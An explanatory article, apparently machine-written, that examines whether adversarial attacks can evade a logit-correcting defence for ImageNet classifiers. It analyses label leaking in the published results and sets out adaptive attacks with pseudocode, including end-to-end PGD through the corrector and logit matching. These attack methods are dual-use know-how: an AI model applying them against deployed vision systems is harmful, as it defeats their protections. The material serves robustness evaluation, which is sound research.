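# Can an Attack Evade a Defence That Corrects a Classifier's Logits, and How Could This Be Shown?

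## What does a logit-correcting defence do, and what would it mean to evade it?

Logit correction defends an image classifier against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second, simpler neural network after it. This network's only input is the list of raw scores, called logits, that the classifier computes for the possible classes. Its output is a new list in which the right class should again have the highest score. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper left open whether some attack exists that the defence cannot correct.

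*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose defences of this general kind, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly. The open question therefore matters, but it is less clear than it looks. Below, the original network is called the base classifier, the added network is the corrector, written g, and the two together are the corrected classifier.

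### Scores, budgets and attacks

For an image x, a classifier computes logits z(x), one number per class. It turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

A toy classifier sorts pictures into three classes (cat, dog and fox). Each picture has three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The cat logit is ten times the first pixel, the dog logit ten times the second and the fox logit ten times the third. A cat picture with pixels (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) therefore has logits (6, 5, 2), which softmax turns into about 72 per cent cat, 27 per cent dog and 1 per cent fox. If someone darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the other two by 0.1, the pixels become (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), the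 logits become (5, 6, 3), and the classifier answers "dog", at about 71 per cent.

The size of that change depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any single pixel, it was 0.1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, it was about 0.17. Under the ℓ0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, it was 3. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a given norm. The budget an attack needs also depends on its aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In the toy example, any ℓ∞ budget above 0.05 is enough to turn the cat into a dog, but a targeted attack aiming for "fox" needs more than 0.2. Li and colleagues worked mainly with untargeted attacks.

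The budget and the aim are part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box covers everything in between. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts knowledge of any defence as part of the white-box case, and explains that this generous assumption is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

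An attacker who can compute the classifier's gradients can use them to find the change made to the cat picture. The attacker starts from a loss function J, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The gradient of J shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it increases J. In the toy example, J increases when the first pixel darkens and when either of the others brightens. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in those directions produces the altered picture above.

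Real networks are far from linear, so a single step often fails. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the true label, α is the step size, and Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued from experiments that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better than PGD. Li and colleagues started PGD from a random point inside the budget and took ten steps of 2/255, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 (16 brightness levels out of 255).

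They also used three other attacks:

- The momentum iterative method (MIM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, follows a running, decaying sum of past gradients, which steadies the steps and helps the search out of poor local maxima.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the borders between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips, which tends to give a very small ℓ2 change.
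- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty, which is positive as long as the wanted wrong class trails in the logits.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the network's weights to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the largest that any permitted change to it can cause. This maximisation is inside the minimisation, so the attacker in the formula always responds to the current weights, whereas logit correction has no such inner step.

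### How Li and colleagues train the corrector

In the toy example, suppose the fox score never rises above 2.5 in unaltered pictures of cats and dogs. The attack pushed it to 3 only because a gradient step on the loss raises the score of every wrong class. A corrector can use this by swapping the cat and dog scores whenever the fox score is above 2.5. The attacked logits (5, 6, 3) become (6, 5, 3), and the answer is "cat" again. Pictures of foxes keep their label, since fox still has the largest score after the swap.

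With 1,000 classes nobody could write such rules by hand, so Li and colleagues have a network learn them. They take a pre-trained base classifier (VGG-16, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, three common image networks) and choose one attack, such as PGD. They run the attack on every image in the ImageNet training set, about 1.3 million in all. They then pass the clean and attacked versions of each image through the base classifier and record both lists of logits, along with the true label. After this they no longer need the images. That was part of the defence's appeal, because it could run where the images are confidential or where there is little capacity for sending data.

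The corrector has 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 10,000 units and 1,000 outputs. (That comes to about twenty million weights, so "simple" refers to the layout.) Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. During training, dropout switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, a common guard against memorising the data. For each training case the procedure draws the clean logits with probability 0.3 and the attacked logits otherwise, and adjusts the corrector's weights to lower the cross-entropy between its output and the true label. Averaged over many draws, the corrector minimises

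0.3 · loss(g(z(x)), y) + 0.7 · loss(g(z(A(x))), y)

where A(x) is the attacked version of x. Training runs through the data 50 times. A deeper corrector did worse on attacked images.

Once trained, the corrector processes every input, attacked or not, and the predicted class is the one with the largest entry in g(z(x)). The system has no separate detector to flag and reject suspicious images. The training data includes clean images so that the corrector learns to leave their logits alone. It mostly does, but it turns some correct predictions into wrong ones. On ResNet-50, it restored the correct prediction for between 67 and 88 per cent of the attacked test images, depending on the attack.

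A is a constant in the training formula. The researchers choose the attack, run it once against the base classifier, and only then fit the corrector to the results. They count this as an advantage over adversarial training, which has to keep generating new attacks as the network changes, and it does save computing time. It also means no attack in the procedure responds to the corrector.

The tests have the same limitation. Li and colleagues define a white-box attack as one whose author has full access to the target model "and how the defender works". In their experiments, however, PGD, MIM, DeepFool and C&W attack only the pre-trained base classifier, and the corrector runs only after the attack has finished. By their own definitions that is a gray-box test, with the classifier known and the defence unknown. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attacker "zero-knowledge" and argue that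 surviving one is a bare minimum, which does not show how the defence will fare against any other attacker. They ask for an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. The published recovery rates are therefore little evidence of whether such an attack could evade the corrector.

### Three readings of the open question

Li and colleagues ask whether there is "an attack algorithm that cannot be corrected by our defender". "Our defender" could mean a single trained network with frozen weights, the training recipe that produces a new corrector for each new attack, or the general idea of repairing a prediction from the logits alone. The answer may well differ between these, mostly because they differ in whether the attacker or the defender can adapt last.

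Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why the order of moves matters. If the attacker has to commit first, the attack is a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. No such distribution exists if the attack depends on the defender's own model. In the experiments with logit correction, the attacker goes first, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as a significant advantage for the defender.

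To state the readings exactly, let err(g, A) be the share of test images that the corrected classifier misclassifies after attack A alters them within the budget. Let τ be the share that counts as a failure. We need such a threshold because even C&W, the attack that Li and colleagues found hardest to correct, left only about a third of the images misclassified.

**The fixed-corrector question.** Is there an attack that beats a corrector already trained and frozen?

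Given g, there exists A such that err(g, A) ≥ τ.

The attacker moves last and may study g for as long as they like. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) calls this order a sequential defend-attack game and identifies it with white-box attacks. In the toy example, the attacker notices that the swap depends on the fox score and leaves the third pixel alone. The logits become (5, 6, 2), no swap occurs, and the answer stays "dog". The measure for this setting is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the corrected classifier gets right under every permitted change. An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

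**The retraining question.** Is there an attack that still succeeds after the defender has trained a new corrector on its outputs?

There exists A such that err(g_A, A) ≥ τ, where g_A is the corrector that the recipe produces from A.

Here the defender moves last, so the attacker must choose a procedure before g_A exists and cannot adjust it afterwards (an attacker who could would again be facing a fixed corrector). Beating the toy's swap rule is no longer enough, because a retrained corrector may find some other trace of the attack in the new logits. Evading such a corrector is hard, but a related case suggests that it may be possible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) studies defenders who adapt their model to the attacked images after receiving them. Its attacks target a set of models that the defender might plausibly end up with, and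 they broke earlier defences of that type.

**The every-corrector question.** Is there a limit that binds all possible correctors on a given base classifier?

There exists τ > 0 such that for every g there exists A with err(g, A) ≥ τ.

The attacker again moves last, but the defender may now pick any function of the logits, of any size and with any training or none. This is a separate question because the limit τ is set before the corrector g is chosen. τ may depend on the base classifier, the images and the budget, but it must hold for every corrector. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao) studies a related question, in which a frozen part of a network limits the robustness of every classifier trained on top of it. For correctors, such a limit could come from logit collisions, which are pairs of permitted images from different classes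 with exactly the same logits.

Li and colleagues probably had the reading about retraining in mind. They train a separate corrector for each pairing of network and attack, and when they tried correctors on attacks from outside their training, the one trained on DeepFool recovered none of the PGD images. If they had meant a single fixed corrector, their own results would already have given an answer, though one could object that nobody built that corrector to withstand PGD. The fixed-corrector question matters more to anyone deploying the defence, since an attacker can usually take their time once a system is running.

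The three answers are related, but a yes to one does not always imply a yes to the others. Beating one frozen corrector does not show that an attack would beat the next one, because retraining may repair the damage. An attack that survives retraining with this recipe may still fail against a larger corrector or a better recipe. A limit on every corrector guarantees that each has some attack that beats it, but possibly a different attack each time, so it does not necessarily provide one attack that survives retraining. The strongest result would reverse the last two quantifiers and give a single attack A, fixed in advance, with err(g, A) ≥ τ for every g. That would answer yes to all three questions, because the attack would succeed whether the attacker or the defender moved last.

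## How well did correction work on the attacks it was trained on, and why?

The corrector repaired most of the damage done by the attack it was trained on. Li and colleagues ran PGD on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Without the corrector, ResNet-50 classified 76.13 per cent of the clean images correctly and 0.00 per cent of the attacked ones. With the corrector, accuracy rose to 72.39 per cent on the attacked images and fell to 73.85 per cent on the clean ones.

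| Base classifier | Clean, no corrector | Clean, corrected | PGD, no corrector | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

This result was surprising in 2019, because logits carry no information about where anything is in the image, and an attack disturbs them far more than the pixels. The DenseNet-121 row is even more surprising, because that network did much better on attacked images than it ever did on clean ones. The likely reason also casts doubt on part of the ResNet-50 result.

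DeepFool was too slow to run on the whole validation set, so the comparison of all four attacks uses 1,000 images, one per class, that ResNet-50 classifies correctly when clean. Each row below is a corrector trained on one attack, and each column is a kind of test image. Bold marks results where the training and test attacks are the same.

| Corrector (ResNet-50) | Clean images | PGD images | MIM images | DeepFool images | C&W images |
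|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD | 96.5% | **75.4%** | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| Trained on MIM | 96.3% | 70.3% | **87.8%** | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| Trained on DeepFool | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | **76.1%** | 19.2% |
| Trained on C&W | 82.8% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | **66.8%** |

Li and colleagues attribute the high figure for MIM to its lack of a random start and its steadier steps, which give the corrector less variety to learn. The corrector trained on C&W spoiled 17 per cent of the clean images, far more than the others did, even though Li and colleagues limited the attack to 25 iterations to save time. The default in the software library they used is 1,000, according to CleverHans' *attacks module*.

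### Attacks from outside the training data

The DeepFool-trained corrector fails on PGD, and the other three correctors also fail badly on at least one attack they weren't trained on. The answer to the fixed-corrector question is therefore yes for all four. For example, the PGD-trained corrector recovers only 10.3 per cent of the C&W images, so err(g, A) is about 0.9. These were standard attacks on the base classifier, and an attacker who also computed gradients through the corrector should do at least as well.

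The comparison mixes two threat models. PGD may change each pixel by up to 16/255, while C&W has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that works. C&W changes are usually small, but Li and colleagues do not report their size, so it is unclear how many of the images that beat the PGD-trained corrector stayed within 16/255. They also did not test a single corrector trained on all four attacks. Such a corrector might well close most of the gaps in the table, but its results would provide little evidence about a fifth attack.

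### Supporting classes

To find out what the correctors had learnt, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each corrected score depends on each input logit. They used the partial derivative

Hᵢₖ = ∂g(z)ᵢ / ∂zₖ

which is the rate at which the corrected score of class i rises as the logit of class k rises. If i is the true class of an attacked image, a large positive Hᵢₖ means that class k helps to pull the right answer up. Class k can also help by pushing the other scores down. To capture both effects, they subtracted the average of Hᵢₖ over all the output classes from its value for the true class. They listed the ten classes with the largest result for each of the 1,000 images, and called the ten that came up most often the supporting classes.

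The same few classes kept turning up whatever the picture showed, rather than relatives of the true class, such as other breeds when the picture shows a dog. "Manhole cover" was prominent for all four attacks. Attacks on ResNet-50 seem to disturb certain logits in a regular way, whatever the image's true class and whichever wrong class the attack produces, and the corrector seems to use this disturbance. Some of it is visible even in the average of the 1,000 logits, which PGD raised in most images.

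Li and colleagues then lowered the logits of the ten supporting classes by 20 and passed the result to the corrector. Correction almost always failed, and the answer usually stayed at the wrong class the attack had produced. This shows that the corrector depends on those logits, but it is not an attack on images, because they edited the logits directly. A real attacker can change only pixels, and would have to find a permitted change that lowers these ten logits while keeping a wrong class on top. A drop of 20 also divides a class's weight in the softmax by almost 500 million, so the corrector's input was far from anything in its training data. Lowering the logits of ten randomly chosen classes by the same amount would have been a useful control, but they report no such test.

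They also proposed that the overlap between two attacks' supporting classes predicts how well a corrector transfers from one to the other. They measured overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The coefficient is 0.97 for PGD and MIM, and correctors transfer well between them. It is 0.86 for PGD and C&W, where transfer is poor. But a symmetric measure cannot explain the results for PGD and DeepFool, which have a coefficient of 0.90 but transfer rates of 54.5 per cent in one direction and 0.0 per cent in the other.

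Where each attack stops explains the results better. DeepFool stops just past the nearest class boundary, so the true class's logit is usually still close to the highest. Li and colleagues found that the most important input for correcting a DeepFool image was always the true class's logit. A corrector trained on such images can do well by promoting the second-highest class when its logit is strong. PGD continues after the label has changed and pushes the true class's logit far down, so the same strategy is useless against it.

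*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the same weakness without any training. The method attacks the altered image a second time, pushing it away from its current label until the label changes. If the first attack stopped near a border between classes, the image tends to return to its original class.

### Why DenseNet-121 did better under attack

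An attack is meant to make classification harder, so a rise from 74.47 to 88.29 per cent suggests that the attacked images contain information about the correct class that the clean ones lack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found the same effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and named it label leaking. They trained a network on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones. The network then scored 76.6 per cent on clean images and between 86.2 and 88.7 per cent on attacked ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the network had learnt to recognise the label from the step. They also trained and tested with an attack that doesn't use the true label and instead targets the class the network rates least likely. Accuracy under that attack stayed below clean accuracy.

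Untargeted PGD also needs a label to move away from, and the trace it leaves is easiest to see in the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

∂J/∂z = p − e_y

where p is the list of softmax probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. The entry for the true class is always negative, and every other entry is positive. The attack climbs this gradient, so it lowers the true class and raises the rest.

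Suppose a picture of a cat has logits (4, 2, 0) for cat, dog and fox. Its probabilities are about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and the gradient is

(0.867, 0.117, 0.016) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016)

The attack pushes cat's logit down and mainly pushes dog's up. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are (0, 5, 0.5) after several steps. The probabilities are then about (0.007, 0.982, 0.011), and the gradient is (−0.993, 0.982, 0.011). The classifier already predicts "dog", but the attack is still pushing cat's logit down, and it is now below fox's, which was the lowest at the start. Anyone who knows that PGD produced these logits can guess the true class by picking the lowest one.

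In a real network the logits do not move independently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient for the pixels as the sum of every logit's pixel gradient, weighted by the entries of p − e_y. A change to the pixels that lowers "cat" will therefore move many other logits as well, which may be how "manhole cover" is affected. Even so, Xuan, Zhu and Li (2023), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, found that the true class's logit fell the most in 99.69 per cent of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their defence uses this finding by cleaning the image and picking the class whose logit recovers most. A test described in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) is similar, but adds noise to the image and looks for a logit that rises.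 Li and colleagues' corrector has a harder task, because it receives only the logits after the attack and must identify from their pattern which one has fallen.

The example also suggests why the corrector needs a hidden layer. A high cat score is evidence for "cat" in a clean picture, but after PGD a very low cat score is evidence for it instead. A single layer gives each logit a fixed weight, so it cannot switch between these two rules. When Li and colleagues removed the hidden layer, recovery from PGD on ResNet-50 fell from 75.4 to 41.9 per cent.

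Correction can work this way even if the base classifier was wrong about the clean image. For example, another cat picture might have clean logits (2, 4, 0), which the classifier already labels as a dog. The first gradient is about (−0.883, 0.867, 0.016), so the attack lowers the cat logit from the first step and may well end near (0, 5, 0.5) again. If it does, the corrector outputs "cat", and the test counts a success on an image that the base classifier never got right.

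### How much of the recovery comes from the leak?

This explanation assumes that Li and colleagues gave PGD the true labels. The formula in their paper uses y, which they define as the image's label, but the library they used, CleverHans, does not require one. If the user supplies no label, CleverHans substitutes the model's own prediction, which its documentation says is to avoid label leaking. Li and colleagues almost certainly did supply the true labels, because the undefended accuracy was 0.00 per cent, which means that at most two of the 50,000 attacked images were classified correctly. ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly 12,000 of the clean validation images, and if PGD had pushed those away from the predicted label, some would surely have ended up with the right one.

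Li and colleagues' figures also allow an estimate of how often the corrector "recovered" an image that ResNet-50 had misclassified when it was clean. Let r be that share. ResNet-50 was right on 76.13 per cent of the clean images, and the 1,000-image test suggests that the corrector recovers 75.4 per cent of such images after PGD. The two groups have to add up to the overall figure of 72.39 per cent:

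0.7613 × 0.754 + 0.2387 × r = 0.7239

This gives r ≈ 0.63. The same calculation for unattacked images, with 96.5 per cent in place of 75.4 and 73.85 in place of 72.39, gives about 0.02. So the corrector repairs nearly two thirds of the base classifier's mistakes on images attacked with PGD, but hardly any of its mistakes on unattacked images.

The 63 per cent is a rough inference. Chance variation in a sample of 1,000 images would allow anything from about 54 to 71 per cent. The sample also has one image per class, which gives difficult classes more weight than they have among all the images that ResNet-50 gets right. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. If the corrector had recovered none of the misclassified images, it would have needed to recover 95 per cent of the others to reach 72.39 per cent.

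No sample is needed for DenseNet-121. The network classified 74.47 per cent of the clean images correctly, so even if the corrector recovered all of those, the other 13.82 of its 88.29 points must come from the 25.53 per cent that the network misclassified when clean. The corrector therefore "recovered" at least 54 per cent of those misclassified images.

Li and colleagues noticed that their result resembled label leaking, but they concluded that it extended the problem. Kurakin and colleagues had found that label leaking vanished with iterative attacks, whereas PGD is iterative and has a random start. Li and colleagues added that their corrector has no access to the altered image. They also concluded that adversarial examples might help classifiers.

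The second point is weak, because the attack's use of the label shows most plainly in the logits. On the first, Kurakin and colleagues only presumed that the more varied and less predictable results of iterative attacks prevent leaking. More recent evidence shows that such attacks can leak a great deal when the defence works by correction. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) studied two defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Both defences average the model's internal features over noisy copies of an image, then move the image's own features towards that average or past it. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with true labels was highest when the attack was strongest, reaching 85.3 per cent, although CLIP without any defence scores only 66.5 per cent on clean images.

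Malik and colleagues also ran the control missing from the work on logit correction. They applied their correction to unattacked images that CLIP had misclassified, and almost none became correct. After PGD attacked these images, the same correction made up to about two thirds of them correct. When they gave credit only for images that CLIP had originally classified correctly, no setting exceeded 66.5 per cent. Unlike logit correction, these defences correct features and need no training, but the pattern is very close to the ResNet-50 estimates. Label leaking is by far the most likely explanation of the DenseNet-121 result.

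It also changes how to read the main result. About 15 of ResNet-50's 72.39 points come from images that it had misclassified before the attack. Without them the figure is about 57 per cent, and the apparent loss of less than four points becomes about 19. The 1,000-image tests on ResNet-50 do not have this problem, because the model classified every clean image in them correctly. But they still measure recovery from attacks that mark the true class.

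### Which attacks would remove the leak?

The simplest change is to have PGD move away from the predicted label, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. This should remove the false credit, because the trace for a misclassified image would then point to the wrong class that the base classifier had chosen. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes label leaking even in networks trained on one-step attacks made without true labels, so this change may not always be enough. When the classifier gets an image right, the predicted label is the true label, so the attack takes the same steps as before and the corrector can use them just as well. Attacking only correctly classified images would also remove the false credit, but neither change makes the attack any harder to correct.

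A targeted attack leaves a different trace because it moves the logits along e_t − p, where e_t has its 1 at the target class t. If the target in the toy example is "dog", this direction at (0, 5, 0.5) is about (−0.007, 0.018, −0.011). The attack lowers the cat and fox logits in proportion to their probabilities, fox more than cat, so the direction no longer singles out cat.

An attack's choice of target also affects how easily the original class can be recovered. In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, a separate group, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), tried to guess a classifier's original answer using only the wrong answer it gave after an attack. On photographs of 365 kinds of scene, they succeeded for 15 to 19 per cent of images after DeepFool and for about 6 per cent when the attack aimed at the least likely class, which depends on the original image. With a random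 target they did no better than chance, about 0.3 per cent. Pushing an untargeted attack further also made the original class harder to guess. Successful guesses after one such attack on AlexNet, an older image network, fell from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent when the wrong class had to reach a probability of 0.9.

These guesses used only the winning class, whereas a corrector sees all 1,000 logits. A random target therefore hides one clue but may leave others, such as a true class that still sits in second place. Morimoto and colleagues do expect attacks to be harder to reverse when they target low-confidence classes or end far from a border. An attacker could also add a penalty for leaving the usual pattern in the logits. Xuan and colleagues note that this is possible, but such attacks were slower and succeeded less often in their experiments. The most thorough option is logit matching, in which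 the attacker brings all the logits close to those of an ordinary picture from another class, so that neither the true class nor the supporting classes stand out.

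## How would an attacker who knows the corrector attack it?

An attacker can treat the base classifier and the corrector as one longer network that takes in pixels and outputs corrected scores. The obvious first attack is to run PGD on this network, just as on the base classifier, since PGD needs only a loss and its gradient. A second attack, logit matching, does not use the corrector at all.

Trying the plainest attack first is the main advice of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the defences' authors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. They make an attack more complicated only after a simple version fails, because the failure of a simple attack is easier to diagnose. Six themes recur in their work:

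- Attack the whole defence, or something close to it, and avoid extra terms in the loss.
- Find the parts on which the defence depends most, and target those.
- Change the objective if a different one is easier to optimise.
- Use a loss that is consistent, meaning that a higher value brings the attack closer to success.
- Try several optimisation methods and settings, including methods without gradients.
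- If the defence trains on attacked images, make sure that the training attack is a strong adaptive one.

### Attacking both networks at once

Written out in full, Li and colleagues' corrector is

g(z) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of its two layers and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Its derivative is the matrix H from the analysis of supporting classes, and for this network

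H = ∂g/∂z = W₂ D W₁

Here D has a 1 on its diagonal for each hidden unit that is passing its value on, and a 0 for each unit that is switched off. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the pixels:

∇ₓ J(g(z(x)), y) = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · Hᵀ · (q − e_y)

where q is the list of probabilities that softmax computes from the corrected scores. From right to left, the factors give the effect of each corrected score on the loss, of each logit on the corrected scores, and of each pixel on the logits. An attack on the base classifier alone uses the same formula without Hᵀ, and with the base classifier's own probabilities p in place of q. Li and colleagues had therefore already computed the one extra factor that this attack needs, but they used it only to explain the defence.

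Nothing in the corrector prevents this calculation. A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, but its input is rarely exactly zero, and software uses 0 as the derivative when it is. The base classifiers also contain many ReLUs, and PGD still reduced their accuracy to almost zero. Dropout is random, but it is normally active only during training. The corrector also adds little computation, about twenty million multiplications on top of the roughly four billion that ResNet-50 performs for each image.

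The procedure is ordinary PGD with g(z(x)) in place of z(x):

```
x′ ← random point within ε of x
repeat N times:
    s ← g(z(x′))
    if the largest entry of s is not y: return x′
    x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ J(s, y)) )
return failure
```

The toy classifier shows what the extra factor does. Its corrector swaps the cat and dog scores whenever the fox score is above 2.5. Suppose PGD starts from the unaltered cat picture and changes each pixel by 0.01 per step.

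| Step | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Corrected scores | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 5, 2) | (6, 5, 2) | cat |
| 6 | (5.4, 5.6, 2.6) | (5.6, 5.4, 2.6) | cat |
| 8 | (5.6, 5.4, 2.8) | (5.4, 5.6, 2.8) | dog |

For the first six steps, the attack proceeds as it would against the base classifier. The fox score then passes 2.5 and the swap restores "cat". An attack on the base classifier alone would continue in the same direction to (5, 6, 3), where the answer is still "cat". In the end-to-end attack, H has changed so that the cat logit feeds the dog score and the dog logit feeds the cat score, which reverses the gradient for the first two pixels. Two steps later, the base classifier is right again, but the corrector changes its answer to a wrong one. A corrector can give an attacker new ways to succeed, because the attacker can target any mistake the corrector makes on nearly normal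 logits.

### Matching another picture's logits

The picture whose logits the attacker imitates is often called the guide. If x_t is the guide, logit matching means solving this problem:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

```
x′ ← random point within ε of x
repeat N times:
    x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇ ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²) )
return x′
```

The gradient is 2 · (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · (z(x′) − z(x_t)). It does not contain the corrector g, so the attacker needs the base classifier's weights and a picture of another class, but not the corrector's weights, its training data or the attack that produced that data. Li and colleagues gave their attackers the same knowledge, so logit matching would have fitted their threat model.

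The attack works because the corrector's only input is the logits, so it must give x′ and the guide x_t the same label if their logits are the same. To be useful on ordinary pictures, the corrector must also keep the classifier's label for most guides. The corrector trained on PGD kept 96.5 per cent of correct clean predictions, so almost any correctly classified guide will do.

In the toy example, suppose the guide is a dog picture with pixels (0.52, 0.61, 0.16), and the attacker can change each pixel of the cat picture by up to 0.1. The first and third pixels can match the guide exactly. The second would have to rise by 0.11 to match, so it can only reach 0.60.

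| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Squared distance from guide | Base classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, unaltered | (6, 5, 2) | 2.01 | cat | cat |
| Cat after PGD on the base classifier | (5, 6, 3) | 2.01 | dog | cat |
| Cat after logit matching | (5.2, 6, 1.6) | 0.01 | dog | dog |
| Dog, unaltered (the guide) | (5.2, 6.1, 1.6) | 0 | dog | dog |

The ordinary attack fooled the base classifier, but the logits it produced were no closer to the dog picture's than the untouched cat picture's were. The toy is unrealistic in one way, since matching its three logits means copying the whole picture. ResNet-50 usually takes 150,528 pixel values and produces 1,000 logits, so there are far more ways to give a picture a dog's logits while it still looks like a cat.

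As the toy shows, the match need not be exact. Suppose the corrector puts the guide's class t ahead of every other class by at least m. Suppose also that moving the logits by a distance d changes the gap between any two corrected scores by at most K · d. Then x′ gets the label t whenever

K · ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖ < m

Every ReLU corrector has a finite K. A defender might make K very large so that only a near-perfect match would work, but the corrector could then give different answers to ordinary pictures with almost the same logits.

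Logit matching is a special case of an older attack, the feature adversary, which alters an input to imitate another image's values at some layer inside a network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used one against a defence that compares an input with training images at every layer. They chose to imitate the image of another class whose values at the first layer were already closest to the input's, which keeps the necessary change small. Even so, their successful images often looked ambiguous or clearly altered to a person, because the first layer holds much of the picture's detail. A corrector takes only the last layer's output, which is much easier for an attacker to match.

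Tramèr and colleagues applied the idea to logits, and *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used their version to test another detector. *Are Odds Really Odd?* describes a variant called logit mimicry, which replaces the single guide with the average logits of all the images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Against a corrector, a real guide may be safer, because it's possible that no real image has logits close to the average.

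Tramèr and colleagues note that matching logits is hard when the base classifier has had adversarial training, because small changes to the input then move its logits much less. Li and colleagues used ordinary pre-trained networks and a fairly generous budget of 16/255, so this difficulty should matter little when attacking their defence. But the attacker would have to match 1,000 logits, compared with ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, and only a test could show how close the match would be.

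A lighter attack would raise a wrong class's logit while penalising any change in the ten supporting classes' logits. But the corrector might still identify the true class from its own logit, and the attacker would have to choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

### Choosing a loss

Tramèr and colleagues found that several evaluations had used losses that were poor proxies for success. Even a perfect optimiser could have maximised these losses without fooling the defence. One such loss was the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can increase this loss by raising every score equally, but the classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer stays the same.

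The attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments have the same fault when the target is the corrected classifier. In the toy example, the base classifier's cross-entropy is 1.35 at logits (5, 6, 3), but the attack fails because the corrector restores "cat". At (5, 6, 2) the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.33, yet the attack succeeds because no swap occurs and the answer stays "dog".

Computing the cross-entropy from the corrected scores removes most of the problem, though not all of it. If the corrected probabilities are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the loss is 0.92 and the answer is still "cat". If they are (0.45, 0.55, 0.00), the loss is only 0.80 but the answer is "dog". A margin loss tracks success exactly:

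M(x′) = maxᵢ≠y g(z(x′))ᵢ − g(z(x′))_y

The margin on the corrected logits is positive when a wrong class leads and negative when the right class does. Logit matching is a reliable objective only near the end of its search. If the logits match the guide's exactly, the attack fools the corrector whenever the guide's corrected label is wrong for x. When the logits are still far from the guide's, moving them slightly closer may not help fool the corrector.

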